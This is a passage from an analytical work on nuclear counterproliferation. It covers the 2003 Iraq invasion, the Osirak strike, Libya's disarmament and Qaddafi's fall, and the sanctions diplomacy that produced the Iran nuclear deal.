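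Wohlforth also thinks that American dominance permitted these wars but did not require them, and the cases support him. The wars over Kuwait, Kosovo and Afghanistan did not begin over a nuclear program. The 2003 war was the only one that put Monteiro's argument about nuclear weapons into practice, and Iraq had no nuclear program at the time. The theory describes a real pressure toward war, but the same pressure applied to North Korea and Iran in those years, and the United States invaded neither.

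### The decision to invade

After September 11, the Bush administration was less willing to tolerate uncertain threats. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Cheney argued in 2001 that the government should treat even a 1 percent chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. A 1 percent chance justifies war only if an armed enemy would do at least a hundred times as much harm as the war. That may be true of terrorists with a nuclear weapon, but it is much harder to show that it is true of a government that can be deterred.

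In August 2002, Vice President Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. That October, President Bush warned that final proof might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. In a joint estimate the same month, the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They expected Iraq to have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it could get the nuclear material from abroad.

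Much of the evidence was poor. Most agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger rested partly on forged documents. The main source on mobile biological weapons laboratories was a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed and who later admitted lying. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

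Analysts had some excuse for assuming the worst, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War. But the administration often left out the doubts that the agencies expressed. Friedman (2014), in *War and Chance*, adds that officials both overestimated the chance that Saddam was pursuing WMD and underestimated the dangers of overthrowing him.

Even if the agencies had been right, the case for attacking in March 2003 would have been weak. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and still lost the Gulf War, so having them again would not have changed the balance of power much. A nuclear weapon would have, but the agencies thought Iraq was probably at least four years from having one. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November, and on March 7 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

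There was time for more inspections, but officials who were already sure that Iraq had a weapons program saw little value in them. In the example above, someone who began 90 percent certain would need four clean inspections in a row before war was no longer worthwhile, assuming that each had an independent 60 percent chance of finding a program if one existed.

The Bush administration had a practical reason not to wait. Iraq had readmitted weapons inspectors under threat of invasion, and Saddam might obstruct them again if the troops went home. The United States could not keep a huge force in the Gulf indefinitely, but it could have kept part of that force there and rotated the troops, at far less expense than a war.

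Inspections might not have prevented the war in any case, because the US government also wanted Saddam gone. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said in 2003 that officials had settled on WMD because it was the one reason for war everyone could agree on. Monteiro describes the aim as both ending the supposed weapons programs and installing a friendlier government.

Saddam also miscalculated. Monteiro writes that Saddam expected France or Russia to prevent the invasion, and thought that if they failed, his army could kill enough Americans to turn the US public against the war. His government fell in three weeks.

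### What the war cost

Nearly 4,500 American military personnel died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, all but about 140 of them after Bush announced the end of major combat on May 1, 2003. Many more Iraqis died, but estimates vary widely. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles news reports and official records, documented roughly 187,000 to 210,000 civilian deaths from violence in the twenty years after the invasion, a count that excludes deaths nobody recorded.

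Researchers have used household surveys to fill that gap, with less precision. The Iraq Family Health Survey, run by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization, estimated 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. For roughly the same period, Burnham and colleagues estimated 655,000 additional deaths from all causes in a 2006 article in *The Lancet*, but the main American association of pollsters censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey. A later survey by Hagopian and colleagues (2013) estimated about 405,000 additional deaths through mid-2011, but its range of 48,000 to 751,000 is too wide to rule out much. The safest reading is a total in the low hundreds of thousands.

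Before the war, the White House budget director suggested it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later counted $815 billion in spending through 2014. The Costs of War project at Brown University puts the total for Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care through 2050.

The United States defeated the Iraqi army quickly and comparatively cheaply. Wohlforth attributes well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990 to the long fights against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The simple theory of preventive war leaves out such fights because it treats the war as over when one side wins. After removing Iraq's government, the United States had to supply another, and the insurgency that followed produced the group that became the Islamic State.

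### Can a limited strike do the job?

A government can avoid an occupation by bombing the weapons program and leaving the enemy's government in place. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes and no Israelis died. Most governments condemned it, but after the Gulf War many American officials came to see it as the reason Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Cheney, the secretary of defense during that war, thanked the pilots for making the job easier.

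Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the strike accomplished much less. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce 1 kilogram a year, Iraq's own scientists 2, France 4, and Israel 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians working at the site. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

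Critics of the inspections argued that Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through that period, and that inspectors afterward accounted for all the fuel.

The strike also seems to have made Saddam more determined. Within months he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, though that took years and the war with Iran may explain some of it. The Iraq Survey Group's report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), found that losing the reactor pushed Iraq toward secret uranium enrichment. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

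The researcher Jeremy Tamsett defended the strike, arguing that enrichment was the harder route and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter replied that France and the inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq also had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so it would probably have had no weapon by then even without the strike.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to conclude that the Israeli attack started a secret weapons program but forced it onto a slower technical path. This fits the evidence better than either side's view. Saddam already wanted a bomb, and in 1975 he had publicly called the purchase of the reactors a step toward an Arab bomb. But he did not put a serious organization behind the effort until after the attack.

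*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for International Security, counts only three targeted attacks of this kind by 2011. The other two were the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43 and Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The brief suggests that a strike works best against a country with little nuclear infrastructure, which may find rebuilding too expensive. A country that can already make bomb material can recover quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, though the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have made it urgent. If it is right, strikes work best early, when there is least evidence that the target is building a bomb.

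A strike that drives a program underground also makes later inspections less useful. If inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden program, a clean inspection lowers the estimated probability that one exists from 50 percent to just 47 percent. In the earlier example, war would still be worthwhile at that probability. A limited strike can therefore make a full invasion look more necessary a few years later.

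### The case for prevention

Defenders of preventive war can accept all this and still ask what would have happened if Iraq had got the bomb. Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The former inspector David Albright, whose figures Reiter reports, estimated that if the program had continued, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and could have made enough for three a year by 1997.

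If Saddam had invaded Kuwait in 1996 instead of 1990, the United States would have had to decide whether to fight a nuclear-armed country to get him out. He might have kept Kuwait and then threatened Saudi Arabia without ever using a bomb. The columnist Nicholas Kristof, whom Reiter also quotes, imagined a nuclear Iraq holding Kuwait and "a chunk of Iran." The United States could probably have deterred a nuclear attack on its own territory, but undoing a conquest would have been much harder. North Korea adds to the argument, because the United States decided against striking its reactor in 1994 and now faces an arsenal it cannot safely attack.

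Containment also cost money. Powell shows that a state may choose war even when its enemy is not getting stronger, if guarding against that enemy forever would cost more than removing it. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel (2006) compared containing Iraq with invading it, using information available before the invasion. They estimated that containment would cost the United States nearly $300 billion, or up to $700 billion allowing for risks such as a later war or a terrorist attack. Their estimates for invasion ranged from $100 billion to $870 billion. They also expected more Iraqis to die under containment than under invasion.

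A reasonable person could have chosen war based on those figures. But direct spending alone had nearly reached the top of the projected cost range by 2014, and the forecast for Iraqis looks far too optimistic given the deaths after 2003. The high estimates of child deaths under sanctions, which made containment look deadly, also turned out to be wrong.

The argument about a nuclear Iraq is strong for 1990, when Saddam had just conquered a neighbor and his nuclear program was advancing. It is much weaker for 2003, because Iraq's ability to build a bomb had declined over the previous twelve years. Bombing did not finish the program in 1991 either. The coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

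## Why did Libya disarm, and what did its fate teach other states?

On December 19, 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and admit inspectors. The Bush administration credited the war, and American officials began urging North Korea and Iran to follow Libya's example. In October 2011, after seven months of NATO bombing, Libyan rebels killed Muammar al-Qaddafi. By then, North Korea was already citing Libya as proof that disarming is a mistake.

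### From Lockerbie to secret talks

Qaddafi seized power in 1969 and soon tried to buy a nuclear weapon, but China, Pakistan and India all refused. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's book, Qaddafi first wanted a bomb for prestige and to counter Israel's. His reasons changed in April 1986, when the United States bombed Libya, hitting his home, after a Libyan-backed attack on a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if its missiles could reach New York.

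Libya's terrorism brought it more trouble than its weapons did. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, 189 of them American. Another bomb brought down a French airliner over Niger the next year, killing 171. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie attack in 1991. When Libya refused to hand them over, the UN Security Council banned arms sales and flights to the country. It later froze some Libyan assets and restricted sales of oil equipment.

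Early in 1992 Libya quietly approached the United States through two former American officials and hinted that it could be flexible on both Lockerbie and its weapons. The State Department refused to talk until it had the suspects. The victims' families had become a powerful lobby, and any contact with Qaddafi was politically dangerous. In 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear program and turned to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear official who sold centrifuge technology on the black market.

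By 1998 African and Arab governments were pressing for an end to the UN sanctions. The United States and Britain offered to suspend them if the suspects went before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. American sanctions would stay in place until Libya gave up its weapons programs. Qaddafi feared the trial was a step toward overthrowing him, and he agreed only after Kofi Annan and Nelson Mandela passed on assurances that it was not. The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on April 5, 1999.

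Secret talks among the three governments began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to give up weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* mentions only chemical weapons in that offer. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first, partly because of the victims' families and partly because their intelligence showed no urgent danger. The talks stopped in 2000, for fear of a leak during the presidential election, and resumed in October 2001. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion, and the Security Council formally ended its sanctions a month later.

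### The last nine months

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya was ready to discuss its weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of Britain's MI6 met Libyan officials several times over the next six months and made little progress. In September, Kappes raised the subject with Qaddafi himself, who angrily denied having any such weapons.

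In early October the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, docked at the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. John Bolton, who knew nothing of the talks, planned a press conference about the seizure, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. Allen and Kappes instead took the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Within two weeks British and American experts were touring Libyan weapons sites, although the Libyans still insisted that the nuclear work was civilian.

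On November 20 Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear program, along with a friendly personal message from President Bush. During a second visit in early December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over a warhead design.

American troops then captured Saddam Hussein, and the pictures alarmed Qaddafi. Libya suggested postponing the announcement and asked again for a promise that the United States would not try to overthrow him. When Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him, Qaddafi said he did not want to look as if he had surrendered to Washington and feared an attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised a positive response from Britain and the United States. Libya's foreign minister made the announcement, and Qaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

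### What Libya gave up and what it received

Libya was far from having a bomb. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes an order for 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Parts began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without its rotor. Libya had also begun installing three small cascades of an older model, with places for 92 machines in total, but it finished none and produced no enriched uranium. The inspectors concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a nuclear weapon.

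| | What Libya had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), centrifuge parts, a warhead design | The United States flew out the first 25 tonnes of equipment and documents in January 2004, and the rest had gone by September |
| Reactor fuel | Highly enriched uranium for a Soviet-built research reactor | Flown to Russia in stages, 2004–2009 |
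| Chemical weapons | 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,390 tonnes of ingredients, 3,563 empty munitions | Munitions mostly destroyed in 2004, mustard agent by 2014, the last ingredients by 2018 |
| Missiles | Five Scud-Cs with a range of 800 kilometers | Removed by March 2004 |

American intelligence thought at the time that Libya might have a warhead by 2007, and Libyan leaders also believed they were only a few years away. Some scholars have since concluded that Qaddafi traded away equipment of little value. Pauly answers that Libya paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant in late 2001 or early 2002, which is a lot to spend on a bargaining chip. Both points can be right, since Qaddafi probably thought he was giving up a program close to producing a bomb, but it was much further from one than the United States believed.

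In return, the United States ended most of its sanctions in 2004. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Early in the talks, the Libyans had asked for a non-aggression pact, and the Americans and British told them to disarm first. Britain signed a letter in 2006 in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territory or political independence. The United States never gave Libya a written security promise. By 2007 the Libyans were complaining of "unmet promises," according to the Arms Control Association's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*.

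### Which explanation fits the dates?

Libya had already handed over its warhead design when Saddam was captured, and the capture made the Libyans hesitate. Vice President Cheney nevertheless liked to point out that Libya's announcement that it would disarm came five days after the news of the capture.

A better version of Cheney's argument credits the invasion. Libya made its approach before the war began, but this is a weak objection because anyone could see the war coming. Libya's reactions to earlier threats are a more serious problem for the argument. After the 1986 bombing, it moved its nuclear work further underground. In 2001, according to Libya's foreign minister, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if it did not get rid of them. Libya helped the United States against al-Qaeda but also bought the warhead design and the enrichment plant.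 For six months after the fall of Baghdad, it admitted nothing about its nuclear program and kept importing parts. Fear probably made Qaddafi want a settlement, but it had also been his main reason for wanting a bomb.

The economic explanation also doesn't fit the timing. Libya revived its nuclear program in the 1990s, when its economy was at its worst. Output fell by 30 percent in 1993, inflation reached 50 percent in 1994, and officers attempted a coup. By 2003, when Libya agreed to disarm, higher oil prices had roughly doubled its oil income from its 1998 low.

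Libya still needed the United States because American companies had built much of its oil industry. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were going to junkyards for spare parts. Once the UN sanctions were gone, the American ones were the only remaining obstacle, and Washington had said what it would take to lift them. This explains why Qaddafi wanted a deal, but not why he was still denying everything in September and then confessed in December.

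A third explanation concerns what the United States demanded and what it offered in return. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, divide American policy into three phases. Under Reagan the real aim was to remove Qaddafi, and pressure achieved nothing because no concession would have made him safe. Under the first President Bush and for most of Clinton's presidency, the United States asked for policy changes and had UN support, but it offered little in return, and the results were mixed. From 1999 it still asked only for policy changes, but it now matched each Libyan step with one of its own.

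Pauly agrees that the United States had to drop its demand for regime change but thinks it did so in 1998, whereas Jentleson and Whytock think the first Bush administration did so in 1991. The evidence is mixed. The five demands that followed the Lockerbie indictments did not threaten Qaddafi's rule, but Washington would not talk to him about meeting them, and the Libyans concluded that it still wanted him gone. Whichever date is right, Libya kept buying nuclear equipment for at least five years afterward. Dropping the demand for regime change made a deal possible, but Qaddafi still had to believe that the United States had dropped it.

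Pauly's own explanation is about how Qaddafi came to trust the American and British governments. They kept Lockerbie separate from the weapons, hid the talks from Bolton and the Israelis, and told the Libyans how much they already knew about the weapons programs. Each new Libyan admission followed one of these disclosures. Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the BBC China interception had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

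A simpler reading of October and November is that Libya had been caught and admitted what it could no longer hide. Jentleson and Whytock lean toward this view of the seizure, and Seif al-Islam had an obvious interest in presenting his family as responding to trust rather than to exposure. Disclosing the evidence both increased the pressure on Libya and reassured it, so one cannot tell from those two months which effect mattered more.

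The events of December 2003 separate the two better. Saddam's capture sharply increased the threat to Qaddafi, who responded by asking for guarantees, as the assurance dilemma predicts. He then went ahead after a telephone call that did not increase the threat. But the call offered only words, and he had already shown foreign experts a warhead design, so he could not easily have gone back to denying everything.

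Each of the four explanations accounts for a different part of Libya's decision. Sanctions gave Qaddafi a reason to deal with Washington, and the change in American aims made a deal possible. The war in Iraq may have hurried him, though he had been making offers since 1992. The private use of intelligence best explains the timing of his confessions in late 2003.

Libya also avoided the problem Iraq had faced in 1995, when admitting to hidden programs made inspectors more suspicious. Kappes and Allen already knew most of what Libya was hiding and had told the Libyans, so their confession looked like cooperation. They knew this only because they had a source inside Khan's network, and the United States had no comparable source in Iraq.

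### Did the 2011 intervention break the bargain?

Protests against Qaddafi began in February 2011, and his forces killed protesters. On March 17 the Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians. NATO bombed Qaddafi's forces until October 20, when rebels found and killed him in Sirte.

Pauly argues that the United States went back on its assurance and that Britain broke a written commitment. He searched the memoirs of President Obama and five of his officials and found no mention of a senior adviser raising the 2003 agreement at the decisive meeting. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

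Defenders of the intervention argue, with good reason, that it had nothing to do with Libya's weapons, since Qaddafi was threatening a massacre and the Security Council had approved the use of force. Nobody had promised to protect him from his own people. In 2003 Bush had spoken of better relations, and of American help if Libya reformed at home. The British letter echoed the UN Charter's ban on using force, but the Charter also lets the Security Council authorize force.

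This is probably right as a matter of law. But Qaddafi had repeatedly asked whether the United States meant to overthrow him, and William Burns, the American negotiator from 2001, had told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. Qaddafi's decision to disarm did not rest on a legal text. NATO could have protected the rebel cities without bombing until the government fell, and such a limited campaign would have been much easier to reconcile with what American officials had said.

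The White House debate points to a more general weakness in such promises. Bush could not bind his successor, which is an ordinary commitment problem. But Obama's advisers do not seem to have weighed the promise at all. They were thinking about the threat of a massacre, and nobody was responsible for raising an eight-year-old understanding with a dictator. A ruler offered a similar deal has to worry that the promise will be forgotten, even if it was sincere.

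It is less certain that keeping his weapons would have saved Qaddafi. He still had about 11 tonnes of mustard agent in February 2011, and the new government later found two chemical stockpiles that he had never declared, but none of these weapons deterred NATO. A nuclear weapon might well have deterred it, but given what the IAEA found, Libya could easily have spent another eight years on its program without building one.

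### North Korea and the "Libya model"

On March 22, 2011, days after the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's disarmament "an invasion tactic," PRI (2011) reported. A longer version of the statement, in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, describes American talk of security guarantees as sweet words meant to coax Libya into disarming. After its third nuclear test, in February 2013, North Korea cited the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programs halfway, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

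North Korea's nuclear policy shows no clear change after the intervention in Libya began in March 2011. It had already tested two bombs by then. Scott Snyder, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations that month, noted that North Korea had rejected the idea of a Libya model and held its first test in 2006, while Qaddafi was still receiving rewards for disarming. Four months after Qaddafi's death, it agreed to the short-lived Leap Day moratorium. Libya's fate gave North Korean officials a good argument for a policy they already had. It may also have made them harder to persuade later, but nobody outside Pyongyang has the records to show whether it did.

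The argument mattered most in 2018, when President Trump was preparing for his first meeting with Kim Jong Un. In late April Bolton, by then national security adviser, said the administration was looking at the Libya model. *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas, 2018) explains that he meant the events of 2003 and 2004, when Libya gave up its program quickly and was rewarded afterward. The North Koreans thought he was referring to the events of 2011. Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, called the comparison "absolutely absurd" and threatened to cancel the meeting. Scoop's *Unsettling the Summits* quotes him as saying that Libya had been only at an early stage of nuclear development, while North Korea was a nuclear weapon state.

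Trump made the confusion worse on May 17, when he rejected the Libya model but used the phrase to mean the war. "We decimated that country," he said, adding that the United States had never offered Qaddafi protection (CNN 2018). He promised that Kim would stay in power with very strong protections if he made a deal, and warned that Kim would suffer Libya's fate if he did not. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning four days later. A North Korean vice foreign minister called Pence's remarks ignorant and stupid, and on May 24 Trump canceled his planned meeting with Kim.

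Trump's version at least paired the threat with an assurance. But Qaddafi had complied, so using his death to show what happens to rulers who refuse reminded the North Koreans of what they feared.

The quarrel did little lasting harm. Trump revived the summit plan within a day, and he and Kim met in Singapore on June 12. North Korea asked to trade disarmament steps for security and economic relief in phases, but it had preferred this approach since 1994, nine years before Libya agreed to disarm. It also had 10 to 20 warheads by then, according to Davenport and Atlas, and could not have shipped its program out in a few months as Libya had.

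### Iran's response

In March 2011 Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, condemned both Qaddafi's killing of civilians and the Western intervention, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei*. He also mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West, and invited Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own. Qaddafi had urged Iran not to build a bomb in a 2009 speech, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011).

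Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in July 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death, so its leaders had not concluded from Libya that no nuclear agreement with the United States was worth having. Libya may have influenced the kind of agreement they would accept. Iran kept its enrichment plants, and Khamenei insisted in March 2015 that sanctions relief be part of the deal itself (The Iran Primer, *Khamenei on Nowruz*). But Iran had refused to give up enrichment for years before the Libyan war, so its terms in 2015 are weak evidence that it learned a lesson from Qaddafi.

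Iran has rejected proposals for a Libyan-style deal. In April 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said at the White House that he would welcome an agreement with Iran like the one with Libya. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called this a dream that would never come true, IranWire reported. A year later, after an attack on February 28, 2026, killed Khamenei, his son and successor promised to protect the country's nuclear and missile capabilities as national assets (Fortune (2026)). By then Iran had itself been attacked after making an agreement, so its leaders had less need of Libya as an example.

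## What did sanctions and negotiation achieve with Iran, and why did the agreement fail?

Iran had far more to bargain with than Libya. It built its own centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 of them. In July 2015 it agreed to remove two-thirds of them and ship out nearly all its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement less than three years later. Iran eventually built a much more dangerous stockpile than the one it had given up, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran twice.

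### From exposure to sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Pauly writes that Israel had discovered the plant and leaked the news to the group. Iran also had a secret weapons project, the AMAD Plan, with a budget of $100 million and orders to build five warheads of ten kilotons each.

In the fall of 2003, with American troops in both Iraq and Afghanistan, Iran's leaders halted the AMAD Plan and suspended enrichment. But they continued some of the weapons research, partly in secret and partly under civilian cover. Iranian files that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 confirm this. Some officials had wanted to race for a bomb and others to make concessions, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei chose a middle course.

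Britain, France and Germany then tried to turn the suspension into a lasting deal. The Bush administration stayed out of the talks and insisted that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Iran restarted its program, and in December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions. That year Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ruled out any promise not to intervene in Iran, saying that security assurances were "not on the table."

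President Obama began more gently, offering talks without preconditions in 2009 and writing to Khamenei twice, but Khamenei did not take up his proposal for direct talks. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, turned down a deal to exchange much of the country's uranium for reactor fuel. In September the United States and its allies revealed a second secret enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, and Obama began looking for tougher sanctions.

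### How the sanctions worked

The United States bought no Iranian oil, so it could hurt Iran only through other countries. It used *secondary sanctions*, which punish foreigners for trading with the target. Under American laws passed from 2010 on, a foreign bank that dealt with Iran's central bank risked losing access to the American financial system. Almost any large bank would give up its Iranian business to keep that access.

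Countries that still wanted Iranian oil could avoid sanctions by cutting their purchases every six months. From early 2013 they also had to hold their payments in local accounts, and Iran could spend that money on little except goods from the same country. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and barred its companies from insuring tankers that carried it. In March 2012 Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

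Sanctions severely damaged Iran's economy. According to the figures Pauly collects, crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and total exports dropped from $145 billion to $98 billion in one year. The economy shrank by 9 percent from 2012 to 2014, the currency lost 56 percent of its value and inflation reached 40 percent. Analysts estimated in 2015 that the economy was 10 to 15 percent smaller than it would have been without sanctions. They assumed that the earlier growth would have continued, so their estimate probably includes some damage caused by Ahmadinejad's economic policies.

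American and Iranian officials opened secret talks in Oman in the summer of 2012. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency the following June after campaigning for sanctions relief, and that August the United States said it might accept a small enrichment program under close monitoring. An interim deal in November 2013 gave Iran access to $7 billion of its frozen money. In return, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and agreed to get rid of its stock enriched to 20 percent.

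### What Iran agreed to in 2015

Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on July 14, 2015. Its main limits took effect in January 2016.

| | Before the talks | Under the JCPOA | Limit due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 2031 |
| Enriched uranium | Roughly 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 2031 |
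| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed, about 10,000 of them running | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching uranium | 2026 |
| Fordow | Enriching uranium | No uranium enrichment | 2031 |

Iran also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for a bomb or two each year, and agreed to a new design that would make much less.

Inspectors could monitor Natanz and Fordow every day, but Iran might have tried to build a bomb at a site they did not know about. The agreement therefore let them track uranium from the mills for 25 years and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20 years. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would have needed hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran objected to a request to inspect a suspicious site, it could delay access for up to 24 days.

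Once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, the UN and the European Union lifted their nuclear-related sanctions, and the United States stopped enforcing most of its secondary sanctions. American companies were still barred from most business with Iran, and sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights stayed in place.

Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to bring back the UN sanctions. The negotiators got around this with a procedure called *snapback*. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was in serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and the old sanctions would then return automatically. The snapback procedure would expire in October 2025.

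### Breakout time

American negotiators judged these limits by *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time does not include the further months needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges are running and how enriched the uranium already is. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and most of the effort of enrichment goes into the first few steps. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Each of Iran's basic centrifuges does about 0.9 SWU a year, so the 5,060 the agreement allowed could do roughly 4,550 SWU a year.

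| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb | Time with 5,060 basic centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.5 percent | 1,300 SWU | 3½ months |
| 20 percent | 340 SWU | 4 weeks |
| 60 percent | 100 SWU | 8 days |

These rounded figures come from the standard enrichment formula. They assume that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and that Iran has plenty of the starting material.

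Before the deal, Iran had tons of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 working centrifuges, which could have done the 1,300 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment needed for a bomb in a little under two months. The American estimate of this breakout time was two to three months. The 300 kilograms permitted under the deal was too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, which would have taken about 4,400 SWU, or close to a year. Most of the gain came from shipping out the uranium, since halving the number of centrifuges would only have doubled the breakout time.

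Pauly calls the choice of a year somewhat arbitrary, but American officials thought it was long enough to detect an Iranian dash for a bomb and destroy the facilities.

### Did pressure produce the deal?

The simplest explanation for the deal is that sanctions hurt Iran until it gave in. The timing fits this explanation, because the secret talks began within months of the SWIFT ban and the European oil embargo. The failure of Obama's outreach in 2009 also suggests that goodwill was not enough.

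Pauly agrees that pressure was necessary but argues that Iran conceded only once it could expect the punishment to stop. Over three decades the United States had imposed overlapping sanctions for nuclear work, missiles, terrorism and human rights abuses, so Iran feared that Washington would lift a sanction and then reimpose it on other grounds. The negotiators therefore kept to the nuclear issue. They listed the companies and banks that would get relief, and the final text barred the United States from reimposing the same sanctions for a different reason. A new Security Council resolution separated the missile restrictions from the nuclear ones, and the two sides settled its wording last.

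Congress could also have wrecked a deal by passing new sanctions. In May 2015 the administration and leading senators agreed on a law that let Congress review the agreement but required a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop it. The law helped in the last two months of the talks, but it came too late to explain why Iran had entered negotiations three years earlier.

Pauly looks to Israel to explain why Iran entered secret talks in the summer of 2012. Israel's leaders came closest to attacking Iran in 2010, when the military chief of staff told them his forces were not ready. The United States refused to supply the heavy bombs and refueling aircraft that would have made an attack easier, and showed Israel the American plans for a strike. It also sent senior officials to visit so often that Israel could hardly find a week when an attack would not embarrass Washington. By the middle of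 2012, the Israeli debate over an attack had died down.

This part of the theory is weaker. The danger of an American attack was growing, because the United States was preparing a bomb that could reach Fordow and visibly moving aircraft to the region. One of Pauly's own sources, the Obama adviser Colin Kahl, says Iran assumed that Israel would never attack without American permission. If so, Iran had little reason to feel safer when Israel changed its mind. No Iranian records from 2012 are available to settle the question.

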